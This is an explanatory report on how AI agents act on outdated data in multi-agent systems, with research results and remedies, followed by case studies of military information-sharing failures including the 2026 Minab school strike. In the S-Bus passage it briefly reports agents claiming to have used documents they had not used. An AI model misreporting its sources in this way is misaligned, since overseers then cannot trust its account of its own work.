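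Strict checks alone don't solve the problem either. A priority field containing a number from 1 to 5 can pass the strictest check on both sides even if the two systems interpret the number differently. The protocols have moved towards strict rules for form and free language for content. For example, A2A 0.3 tolerated replies that mixed two message patterns, but version 1.0 rejects them with an error. This makes format errors easier to find but doesn't help detect misunderstandings about meaning.

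The two approaches work best together. When a strict check rejects a date and explains why, the flexible model can correct it. Developers can also make values harder to misread by having the schema accept only "most urgent" or "least urgent" instead of a number, putting the unit in the field's name, and writing dates with the year first. For anything a schema can't express, the recipient can state its interpretation before acting. If the maintenance agent had replied "least urgent, repair by 2 March", the retailer's agent would have had the information it needed to object.

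## How do agents come to act on data that is no longer true?

An agent acts on outdated data when a fact it has copied into its context window later changes at the source but not in the copy. In a 2026 test of three models, agents answered 15 to 24 of 40 questions correctly when they were not notified of such a change, and 23 to 31 when they were. Refreshing the facts may not be enough, because an agent can still follow a plan that another agent made from the old ones.

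### How a copy becomes stale

A tool result shows what was true when the tool ran. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains a shop's software. The agent reads a settings file that sets the free-shipping threshold at 100. Someone else then lowers it to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no, because its context window still contains the old figure.

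Liu and colleagues call a tool result stale if it is still in the context but differs from what the agent would get by reading the same source again. This definition leaves out cases where the source itself is out of date, such as the diary that still gave the old passport's expiry date.

The risk depends on how often the fact changes and how long the agent takes to act on it. If changes come at random, on average every *T* hours, the chance that a fact has changed within *t* hours of reading is

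1 − e^(−t/T).

If a fact changes every two hours on average and an agent acts on it 30 minutes after reading it, the chance that the fact is stale by then is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. If the action depends on three such facts that change independently, the chance that at least one is stale is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. In a pipeline, the delay starts when the first agent reads the fact, so the time taken by each handoff adds to the risk.

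### Two agents and one record

When several agents can edit the same record, an agent working from a stale copy can also damage the record. Suppose a flight agent and a hotel agent share a travel budget of €1,000.

| Time | Flight agent | Hotel agent | Budget left, according to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads €1,000 | | €1,000 |
| 10:01 | | Reads €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 10:03 | Books a €500 flight and writes €500 | | €500 |
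| 10:04 | | Books a €400 room and writes €600 | €600 |

The record shows €600 when only €100 is left, because the second agent's write erased the first's. Both agents subtracted correctly, and neither saw an error. Database engineers call this a lost update.

In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to one unprotected shared entry and found silent overwrites in all 20 trials. A month later, in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a ByteDance agent application, using the project's own test.

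A version number can prevent the damage. If the record was at version 7 when both agents read it, the flight agent's write makes it version 8. The hotel agent's write, which is marked as based on version 7, then fails, and the agent has to read the record again. But this protects only the record. If the room had cost €600, the hotel agent would already have booked something the budget couldn't cover. Deducting the money before booking would be safer.

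### What carries over from computer hardware

Computer designers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Each processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so one processor may change a value while another still has the old one. Cache coherence means keeping the copies of a value in agreement. When a processor writes a new value, the hardware either invalidates the other copies or updates them.

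Memory consistency concerns the order in which writes to different places become visible. Suppose an agent updates an itinerary and then marks it as ready. If another agent sees the mark before the update, it will book the old itinerary.

Khan found an ordering fault of this kind in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. Its standard component for tool calls runs all the calls from one turn at the same time. In a test with simulated tools and delays, GPT-4o mini had to set up a database in five steps, the last of which opened it to live traffic. The steps took effect in the wrong order in 22 of 30 runs. The log still listed the results in the right order, so a developer reading it would have seen nothing wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by making one call at a time.

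*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni et al., 2026) compares two ways of organising agents' memory. Agents that share one store can easily reuse each other's work, but they can also overwrite it or read old versions. Separate stores keep agents from interfering with each other, but their information diverges unless the agents synchronise it. Most real systems combine the two.

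Agents can also use version numbers, invalidation and updates. A processor can't use a copy once the hardware has invalidated it, but an agent's context window normally keeps the old value and adds the new one as extra text, so the model may still rely on the old value.

It is also harder to tell which data an agent used than which data a processor used, because a processor requests each value by its address, while a model can draw on anything in its context window. S-Bus, a server that logs what each agent fetches, matched only 26.1% of agents' references to something they had fetched in the same step. Logging the whole session raised this to 99.8% of the references agents reported, but agents often claimed to have used documents they had not used.

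Yu and colleagues add that conflicts between agents' memories are often about meaning, which hardware does not have to interpret. Agents also send emails and make payments, which cannot be undone by correcting memory later.

### Does it help to tell the agent?

Liu and colleagues tested several ways to handle a file that changes after an agent has read it. They took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document, and stored the documents as files. In each task, they replaced a supporting fact with a false one, waited for the agent to read it, and then restored the original. The agent had to answer from the restored file, although its context window still contained the false version.

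| What happens after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 13,000 |
| The agent gets an alert that the file has changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 13,800 |
| The agent must view the old and new text before answering | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 22,000 |
| Software repairs the context | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 11,800 |
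| No change took place (for comparison) | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 7,600 |

Concord, the software in the fourth row, records the source of each tool result. When a source changes, Concord corrects the agent's copy directly if the edit is small. After a larger edit, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the file again. The model then no longer has to choose between two versions.

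The alerts helped mainly when the agent reopened the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it did so, compared with 6 of the other 22. In most of those 22, the alert came only when the agent was already trying to answer.

Concord's perfect score comes from favourable conditions. Every change went through an editing tool that Concord monitored, and it would have missed edits made any other way. The restored facts were also true and came from a public data set, so the models may have learned some answers in training, which would raise the scores in every row. More importantly, Concord repairs tool results but not the summaries, plans and decisions that an agent has already based on them.

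### Conclusions that outlive their facts

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) examines plans that stay in memory after the facts they were based on have changed. In its example, a planning agent reads an order and stores a plan to ship it. The customer then cancels. A second agent retrieves the latest order record, which shows the cancellation, and the latest plan, which nobody has replaced. It ships the goods as planned, even though each item it retrieved was the newest version.

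A check for this failure has to compare three versions of each input *x*. H(x) is the version its owner has now, C(x) is the one the acting agent holds, and F(x) is the one the plan used. The agent's memory is up to date if C(x) = H(x), but the plan is up to date only if

F(x) = H(x) for every input x that matters to the action.

In the shipping example, C and H are both version 4, while F is version 3. Fetching the order again cannot reveal the problem because it changes only C.

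In 30 trial runs without any check, only three of the acting agents had an old copy of the requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on the original requirement. In 15 runs, the agent had the revised requirement but still followed the old plan and took the wrong action.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, PlanFence, attaches the exact version of each input to a plan when an agent stores it. Just before an important action, it checks with each input's owner that the version is still current. If any version has changed, PlanFence requests a new plan once, and blocks the action if that plan is also out of date.

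PlanFence was tested on 30 tasks, each with five agents running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, and one requirement that changed after the planning stage. All 30 tasks succeeded. A comparison system that only refreshed the agent's memory failed every time, but it could not have succeeded, because it refreshed the memory after the agent had chosen its action.

In a fairer comparison, the memory was refreshed before the agent chose. The agent then took the right action in 28 of 30 tasks, but no task succeeded, because an auditing agent with old data undid the correct action. Every agent that can change the result, including those that check the work, therefore needs current data.

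Versions go missing partly because agents don't pass them on when they hand over work. S-Bus can reject a change that relies on outdated data, but by default it checks only what the acting agent fetched in its own session. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, it missed all 30 outdated plans because the planner had read the old requirement in a different session. When each plan came with the versions of its inputs, S-Bus caught all 30.

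### Changes that nobody states

Agents can use version numbers to detect changes to files and database records, but much of what an assistant remembers comes from conversation. Suppose a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. Nobody has edited a record about cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest a bike ride.

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios of this kind and hid them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of the scenarios, the later remark concerns the same attribute as the old fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, it concerns a related attribute, as with the broken leg. Each scenario comes with three requests.

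The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine models tested, and for CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own memory system, which runs on the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

| Request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same attribute | Gemini 3.1 Pro, related attribute | CUPMem, same attribute | CUPMem, related attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
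| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Asks for help that depends on the new situation | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 only 15.7%. Gemini could usually identify an outdated fact when asked directly. But if the user asked for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", it usually accepted the outdated assumption. This is also a concern for multi-agent systems, because one agent's instructions to another often include similar assumptions.

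Adding a memory system often made little difference. LightMem, for example, found the new evidence for 77.5% of direct questions but ranked the old memory first in 88.2% of them. When a new remark arrived, it usually found the matching old memory, but marked only 3.3% of those memories for revision. CUPMem checks which old memories still hold as soon as a new remark arrives. This raised GPT-4o mini's average from 8.7% to 68.0%, though CUPMem was still worse than Gemini at applying the new situation to an ordinary request.

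The benchmark may be too strict in places. In one example from the paper, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to infer that the user has moved, but the user could be travelling. The scenarios also involve only one assistant and one user, and the newest models tested came out in early 2026.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the same weakness in agents that keep information between tasks. A months-old summary can override new evidence because the search ranks it higher and nothing marks it as expired. The survey found that research had focused more on storing and retrieving such information than on correcting or removing it.

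### How often does stale data matter?

The Berkeley count of multi-agent failures had no category for stale data, so Khan searched its public traces for cases where one agent read a value, another changed it, and the first then finished its work from the old value. Khan's software could parse 600 of the 1,242 traces and found no such cases in them. Few of the systems that produced the traces let agents read and rewrite the same data, so this failure had little chance to occur.

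The failure is common where agents share editable data. Khan ran six workflows based on published examples for two agent frameworks, each for 100 sessions with GPT-4o. Five had no shared editable data and produced no failures of this kind. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and the failure occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions. These results describe particular designs and can't be used as a general rate.

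Many of these cases are also harmless. In one, the planner changed a task from "Plan and execute the organization of a digital file storage system" to "Continue executing" the same task. To test how often the old value mattered, Khan gave agents both the old and the new value and compared their decisions. A reviewer's assessment changed in all 43 cases, an engineer's solution in 18 of 33, and an editor's text in none of 100.

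In all these cases, the reviewer's "old value" was an empty entry, because the reviewer had opened the document before anyone had written it. This makes the result less striking, since the problem was bad timing more than outdated information. In a separate test with actual old values, an agent had to set a ticket's priority, and its decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. The difference between the old and new values mattered mostly when they fell on different sides of a boundary between priorities.

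### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps and expiry times | Extra reads of facts that haven't changed | A fact changes before it expires |
| Reading again before acting | A delay before each action | The source is out of date, or changes just after the check |
| Locks, which let one agent at a time use a record | Other agents wait or lose their work | An agent stops while it holds the lock |
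| Version checks, which reject changes based on an old version | A new attempt after each rejection | An agent uses old data but writes nothing |
| Change notices | A message to every agent for every change | The model ignores the notice |
| Invalidating whatever came from the changed fact | A record of the inputs to each plan | The record omits an input |

Developers can calculate an expiry time if they know how often a fact changes. For a fact that changes every two hours on average, keeping the chance of staleness below 5% means discarding the copy after −120 × ln 0.95 minutes, or about six minutes. Adding only a date is less reliable, because the model still has to act on it. Most models failed on STALE even though its histories were in chronological order.

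Rereading a fact one minute before acting lowers the chance that it is stale from 22% to about 0.8%. With three facts, the chance that at least one is stale falls from 53% to 2.5%. A fact can still change after it is reread, and in one of Chen and colleagues' live runs, an input changed between PlanFence's check and the action.

Khan compared locks with version checks in three small workflows, running each combination 100 times with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of sessions in which an agent finished its work using an old value.

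| Workflow | No protection | Locks | Version checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor and a reviewer share a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A planner writes, then an executor reads | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three agents handle a support ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

Version checks missed 3% of the ticket sessions because the software ran them only when an agent wrote data. They did not catch an agent that read an outdated ticket and passed on its conclusion in a message.

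Locks raised the cost of a ticket session by about 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had little effect on the cost of the other two workflows. Version checks increased token use by about 8% in one workflow and had no clearly measurable effect on it elsewhere. But both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every session of the first workflow, so the low cost was for an unfinished review.

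Khan also measured how many extra tokens agents use when they retry rejected attempts. Across 155 sessions with GPT-4o mini, version checks increased token use by about 1.08 times the share of attempts they rejected. If they reject 10% of attempts, the agents use about 11% more tokens. Version checks therefore add few extra tokens unless agents often edit the same record.

Protecting every edit from being overwritten can also make a shared text worse. When several agents wrote in the same S-Bus entry, the result contradicted itself in 100% of cases with protection and 85.6% without, because overwriting removed some of the contradictions along with the lost work. Agents that write one document together should take turns or have somebody reconcile their contributions.

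The choice between change notices and checks before acting depends mainly on how often the data changes. Suppose there are *N* agents and ρ changes per action, and a notice to one agent costs *c*. Notices then cost ρ(N − 1)c per action. Checking *d* inputs at a cost of *q* each comes to dq, however often they change. The two are equal when

ρ = dq / ((N − 1)c).

This formula covers network traffic, but Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in delays when they simulated five agents on a mobile network. As changes rose from one every four actions to 16 per action, the delay from notices grew from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds per action, while the delay from PlanFence's checks stayed between 143 and 237 milliseconds. They recommend notices up to about one change per action and checks above that. An agent that acts every half hour on a fact that changes every two hours has ρ = 0.25, so notices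 would suit it better. In these tests, software compared the versions, so an agent could not fail to act on a notice as GLM 5.2 did.

When a fact changes or an agent withdraws a plan, work that depended on it may also need to be removed. In 600 of Khan's sessions, a supervisor could withdraw a plan after another agent had acted on it, and did so in 120. Without further measures, the dependent result remained in all 120 sessions. Software that tracked which agent had read the plan removed the dependent result every time, as its design guarantees, but only because the results were still inside the system.

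Replanning also takes time, during which the facts may change again. When Chen and colleagues simulated a two-second replanning delay and two relevant changes per second, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. When changes came at the same rate but affected only irrelevant data, all 30 went through. If inputs change faster than agents can replan, developers would have to either hold the relevant ones fixed briefly, for example with a lock, or accept that agents will act on slightly old data.

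## How has information failed to reach the right people in military command?

Information can fail to reach the right people in military command even when somebody on the same side already has it. In 1994, a US radar crew marked two helicopters as friendly but did not warn the fighter pilots who were about to shoot them down. Before September 2001, the CIA knew that a future hijacker had a US visa, but the FBI did not find out for over a year and a half. In 2026, US missiles hit an Iranian school where a US analyst had noted changes seven years earlier. Sharing everything is a poor remedy, because commanders can miss a vital fact among thousands of others.

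### Two helicopters over Iraq, 1994

After the 1991 Gulf War, US and allied aircraft patrolled a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters on patrol there shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi "Hind" gunships. The crew of an AWACS, a large radar plane whose controllers tell pilots who else is in the area, was supposed to prevent this.

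Military aircraft recognise each other with a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). One aircraft sends a query, and the other's equipment replies automatically with a code. That day, aircraft used code 42 over Turkey and code 52 in the no-fly zone. The helicopters kept using code 42 in Iraq. According to Time's *So, Who's to Blame?*, the daily orders that the Air Force sent the helicopter crews specified code 42, so the crews may have followed their instructions.

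The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for flights on their way to the zone. The lead F-15 pilot used a different frequency to report entering Iraq, as Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 77656* notes, so the two groups of pilots could not hear each other.

The AWACS crew could have corrected both problems. One controller and his superior officer had labelled the helicopters as friendly on their radar screens. But they didn't tell the helicopter pilots that their code was wrong or direct them to change frequency, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

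In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer, reconstructs the last minutes. The helicopters stopped near the border, took off again and flew into mountains that hid them from the AWACS radar. The controller who had been following them assumed they had landed and removed their symbol from the screen. Moments later, at 10:22, the lead F-15 pilot reported a slow, low aircraft. A second controller, who handled traffic inside the zone, replied that he had nothing there. The helicopters' signals then reappeared on the AWACS screens, but nobody told the fighter pilots that these might be the Black Hawks. The two controllers normally sat side by side, but one had moved because a console was broken.

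The lead F-15 pilot queried the aircraft for code 52 and got no reply. A separate, encrypted query produced a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. He flew past for a closer look and reported two Hinds, and the AWACS controller acknowledged the report. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman answered that he saw two aircraft. The lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds. The two pilots fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

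### Individual mistakes or normal practice?

The Air Force's accident inquiry found that a chain of events led to the shootdown. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the inquiry in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) and concluded that its report gave a sound overview of the facts, with a few exceptions. In 1998 testimony, GAO said the chain of events began with the task force's failure to give its components clear guidance.

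The inquiry also faulted individuals. Stars and Stripes (1994) reported that the AWACS crew was on its first mission in the region, and that its commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not qualified for duty. General John Shalikashvili, the highest-ranking US officer, said that a "shocking number" of people had failed to do their jobs properly. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that two officers lost their posts, including the general who shared command of the operation.

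Snook agrees that these errors occurred, but asks why so many trained people made them on the same morning. His answer is practical drift, the slow movement of everyday practice away from written rules. Each group adjusts the rules to suit its own work, and this causes no trouble until two groups have to rely on each other. For example, AWACS controllers had become used to leaving Army helicopters on the wrong frequency, because the helicopters usually landed soon after entering the zone. The written rules also said that fighters should enter the zone first. The F-15 pilots didn't know the helicopters were exempt, so they expected no friendly aircraft ahead of them.

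This explains more than individual carelessness does. A controller who sees the wrong code every week has no reason to report it, but a new controller might. The explanation is incomplete, however, because the AWACS crew had labelled the two helicopters itself and still had eight minutes to remember them.

### What US agencies knew before September 2001

The next case involves intelligence agencies and the FBI's police work rather than military command, but it changed how the US government, including its armed forces, thinks about sharing information. The main source is the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001.

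In January 2000, the CIA watched suspected al-Qaeda members meet in Malaysia. It learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa. Two months later, it learned that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA put neither man on the watchlist that border officials used, and the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the agency told the FBI about the visa at the time. Both men lived for a while in San Diego and later helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

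The FBI came close to learning about Mihdhar's visa at a meeting in New York in June 2001. An FBI analyst showed photographs from the Malaysian meeting to FBI agents investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of a US warship, the *Cole*. A CIA analyst in the room knew about the visa, but nobody asked him about it and he did not volunteer it. He later said that he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst said she had assumed that he would speak up if he knew anything.

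Legal rules also limited information sharing. Intelligence and criminal investigations have different requirements for getting permission for surveillance. In 1995, the Justice Department limited how intelligence and criminal investigators could work together, to keep prosecutors from using intelligence surveillance to get around the criminal requirements. Staff called these limits "the wall", and many came to believe the limits were stricter than they were.

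In late August 2001, the FBI finally learned that Mihdhar was in the country and began to look for him. An agent on the *Cole* case asked to help, but FBI headquarters told him he couldn't because he worked on criminal cases. The Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules, and that he could have joined the search. Headquarters had also marked the search request as routine, which gave the New York office 30 days to act on it, and the attacks came less than two weeks later.

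The Commission also criticised the principle of "need to know", under which people receive secret information only if their work requires it. The principle requires somebody to know in advance who will need a fact, which is often impossible when the fact only becomes important in combination with another, as the visa did with the photographs. The Commission found that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but gained little by sharing, so withholding information was safer. It wanted a "need to share" to balance the need to know.

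One of its proposals was to write each report in layers. The first layer would give the information in a form that many people could read, and a separate, restricted part would explain how the agency obtained it. Readers who needed more could ask for it. In Mihdhar's case, a border official would have needed only his name and an instruction to stop him, not an account of the surveillance in Malaysia.

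It is uncertain whether better sharing would have prevented the attacks. The Commission thought finding Mihdhar and Hazmi might have disrupted the plot, but the agencies did not know about other hijackers who were already in the country.

### A school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, several news organisations reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the region, was responsible. Centcom had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to a New York Times report quoted in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*.

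The building had once been part of a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, dates the change to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and the building gained three public entrances. The DIA's target data still listed it as part of the base. An agent with a stale copy can reread the source, but that would not have helped here because the source was out of date.

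In 2019, a U.S. intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site of what would later be a deadly strike on a school in Iran. The analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database, and the remark never reached commanders, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the same building several more times in later years without updating the database. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the investigation, and it isn't clear from their account whether the analyst wrote that the building was now a school. A vaguer note might not have stopped the strike even if it had reached commanders.

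The targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering data by hand. The Pentagon plans to replace it with a system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. MIDB is also the official source for no-strike lists, which name places that US forces must not attack. The same missing update may therefore have left the school among the possible targets and off the no-strike list.

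Outdated targeting entries are a wider problem. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating the entries for the most important targets there took more than a year. Staff can keep an entry current only by checking the place again, and they have little reason to check places where nobody expects a war.

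The planners had further chances to notice the error in the days before the strike. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the order for such a large attack left less time to finalise the targets, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), another Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times. Even if 99.9% of target entries were correct, a list of 1,000 would contain one wrong target on average.

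Officers at Centcom reportedly set the coordinates from the DIA's data without comparing it with current images. The school had a website and appeared on online maps, so information about it was easy to find. US doctrine includes target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg reported in June that Centcom had vetted targets before the war. If so, either Centcom did not vet this target or the vetting missed the school.

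The Pentagon also had specialists in preventing civilian deaths, but it had cut their number by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials involved in the investigation said none of the specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave them out of planning. It is unclear whether they would have found the mistake.

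Accounts of the death toll differ. The Los Angeles Times reported nearly 200 dead in June, including an estimated 120 children, and more than 150 in September, including at least 123 children. The Associated Press reported more than 165 in *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), Just Security at least 165, and The Week at least 175. The Iranian state outlet Press TV reported 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Reports also disagree on whether two or three missiles hit the site.

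### What is known about the role of AI

The outdated entry and the unconnected tool were record-keeping failures that could have happened without AI. The argument is about what happened to the entry afterwards.

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the site went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Palantir's Maven software combines data from more than 150 sources and helps staff plan operations. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. The officials said some Centcom staff relied on the software too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

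Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. After the strike, it added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests, but does not prove, that Maven had no such check in February. If it had none, the staff would have been relying on a review that nobody was doing.

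No published evidence shows that AI chose the school, or that planners without Maven would have noticed the error. Just Security reported that officials thought an AI system was unlikely to be the source of the mistake. It also warned that software can make an old classification look more reliable than it is, because a planner sees a finished recommendation but not the age of the record behind it.

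The investigators' report might settle the matter, but the Pentagon has not released it. The investigators submitted their findings in April, and Centcom was still reviewing them in June. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review. In October, unnamed sources said senior officials intended to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress were considering measures to force its release. There was no public sign of the report by early December.

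A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Just Security had argued earlier that a mistake based on old data would probably not meet the intent standard for prosecuting a deliberate attack on civilians. Both say the attackers had a duty to verify the target. The law of war requires planners to do everything feasible to check that they are not aiming at civilians, so they cannot simply rely on another agency's record.

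### Why the systems still don't connect

In April 2025, ten months before the strike, GAO warned about disconnected systems. Its report *Defense Command and Control* assessed Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon effort to let all the armed services and US allies share data. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for the effort in the 2025 budget year.

Much of the work in operations centres still depends on what the Pentagon calls the "swivel chair". An analyst turns between several screens showing data from separate systems and types the relevant parts into yet another system. Some of this is unavoidable when the systems use different formats or levels of secrecy. But a fact gets from one system to another only if an analyst notices it and has time to copy it.

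GAO identified excessive secrecy as a major barrier to sharing data. An agency can mark its data as secret, or as closed to foreigners, but the marking is difficult to remove even if everyone agrees that it was too strict. The armed services can decide how secret their data is, but this doesn't give them authority to move it between levels. Officials did not know of anyone working on a solution, and the leaders of the data-sharing effort told GAO that the problem was outside their remit.

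Missing agreements between allies also cause gaps. The United States may have agreed to share data with both Australia and Japan, but if those two countries have no agreement with each other, they can't use the same network. A network for ten countries therefore needs 45 agreements, one for each pair.

The services and regional commands were also building their own systems, and several commands could not explain how their work contributed to the common goal. Organisations did not share lessons well, even from successful experiments. GAO recommended a framework to guide spending and measure progress, a way to share lessons, and a plan to deal with barriers such as secrecy. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly agreed with the first.

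Some of the experiments worked. Centcom said new ways of sharing and processing data let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. An Army corps that processed 55 targets a day thought it might eventually reach 5,000 with AI. A single team working around the clock, one target at a time, would have 26 minutes per target at the lower rate and about 17 seconds at the higher one. More teams could work in parallel, but that wouldn't give the commander who has to approve the results any more time. GAO measured the successes it reported by speed and volume, not by whether the targets were right.

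### The case for sharing less

More information can make a decision worse. In February 2010, a US helicopter attack in Afghanistan killed 23 civilians after a surveillance drone's crew failed to report clearly that the group included children. The New York Times reported in 2011 that military officials saw information overload as an underlying cause. The crew had been watching video while handling dozens of text messages and radio calls, and they did not give enough weight to the reports of children they had received.

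Hindsight also makes the important facts seem more obvious than they were. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter showed that US officials had many signs of a coming Japanese attack in 1941, along with many more that pointed elsewhere. Likewise, investigators searched for the visa and the 2019 remark after they knew what had happened, but an official at the time would have seen each one among thousands of other reports.

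The historian Martin van Creveld argues in *Command in War* (1985) that an army short of information can either try to collect and process more or organise itself to need less. He finds that the second has generally worked better, because war produces uncertainty faster than headquarters can remove it. A unit that can act on what it sees doesn't have to send everything upwards and wait for an answer. Unequal information is then part of the design, since the unit knows the ground and the commander knows the overall plan. The Pentagon has moved some way in this direction. It once described its goal as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

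Secrecy also has benefits. A captured soldier can't reveal a plan he never knew. If each person with access to a secret has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with 100 people and 63% with 10,000. After 2001, for example, the State Department made many of its diplomatic messages available on a secret military network, partly to improve sharing. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department responded by cutting the network's access to them.

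These are reasons not to share everything with everyone, but they do little to excuse the failures above. In each case the missing fact was short and the person who needed it could be identified, though in the visa case only if someone had thought about where Mihdhar might go. The F-15 pilots needed one sentence from a crew that was already talking to them, and the border officials needed two names. At Minab, the remark only had to reach the database that planners were already using, which would have given commanders nothing more to read.

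### Habits that guard against these failures

Armed forces developed most of their routines for passing information reliably long before computers. The simplest is the read-back, in which the recipient of a radio message repeats it and the sender corrects any mistake. If a headquarters gives a position as "grid 4152" and the unit reads back "grid 4125", the sender hears the error before anyone moves. The read-back takes a few seconds and requires the sender to pay attention to the reply.

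A read-back shows only that a message was received correctly. When the lead F-15 pilot reported Hinds and the AWACS controller acknowledged it, the message had got through, but the identification was wrong. Asking whether any friendly helicopters were in the area would have been more useful. A reply can also be true without answering the question. The wingman said he saw two aircraft but did not give their type. The lead pilot could have insisted on hearing the type from him before firing.

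For longer orders, armies use a back-brief, in which subordinates explain in their own words what they must do and how they plan to do it. This can reveal a misunderstanding that repeating the order word for word would hide. It also takes much longer, so it suits planning better than conversation between pilots.

A statement of intent gives the purpose of an order as well as the task. Suppose a company is ordered to hold a bridge so that a supply column can cross the river by dawn. If the company finds the bridge destroyed but a shallow crossing nearby, it can secure the crossing without waiting for a new order. Knowing the purpose also helps the company decide what to report. A broken-down lorry on the far bank doesn't matter for holding the bridge, but the supply column needs to know about it.

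Commanders can make this more explicit by listing the facts that would change their decision, which US forces call the commander's critical information requirements. Staff then know what to send at once and what to leave for a routine report, which reduces overload. But somebody has to think of the right facts to list. A list for Minab might have included any sign of civilian use at a target, which would have given an analyst who saw the fence a reason to report it and somebody to report it to. The 2019 remark was made years before there was an operation or a commander to write such a list.

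A unit can send a liaison officer to work in another unit's headquarters and meet information needs that nobody has listed. The officer knows what the home unit is doing and cares about, hears the other unit's plans as they develop, and can recognise a fact that matters to both. Someone who knew the helicopters' schedule and sat with the F-15 squadron could have mentioned the flight at the morning briefing.

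Liaison depends on whether the liaison officer has the access, time and authority to share information. The CIA and the FBI had exchanged staff before September 2001. In August 2001, an FBI analyst working at the CIA reviewed messages from early 2000 and realised that Mihdhar had entered the United States. Other FBI staff had worked at the CIA during the intervening 19 months, while the visa information was in its files.

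## How do channels between machines differ from channels between people?

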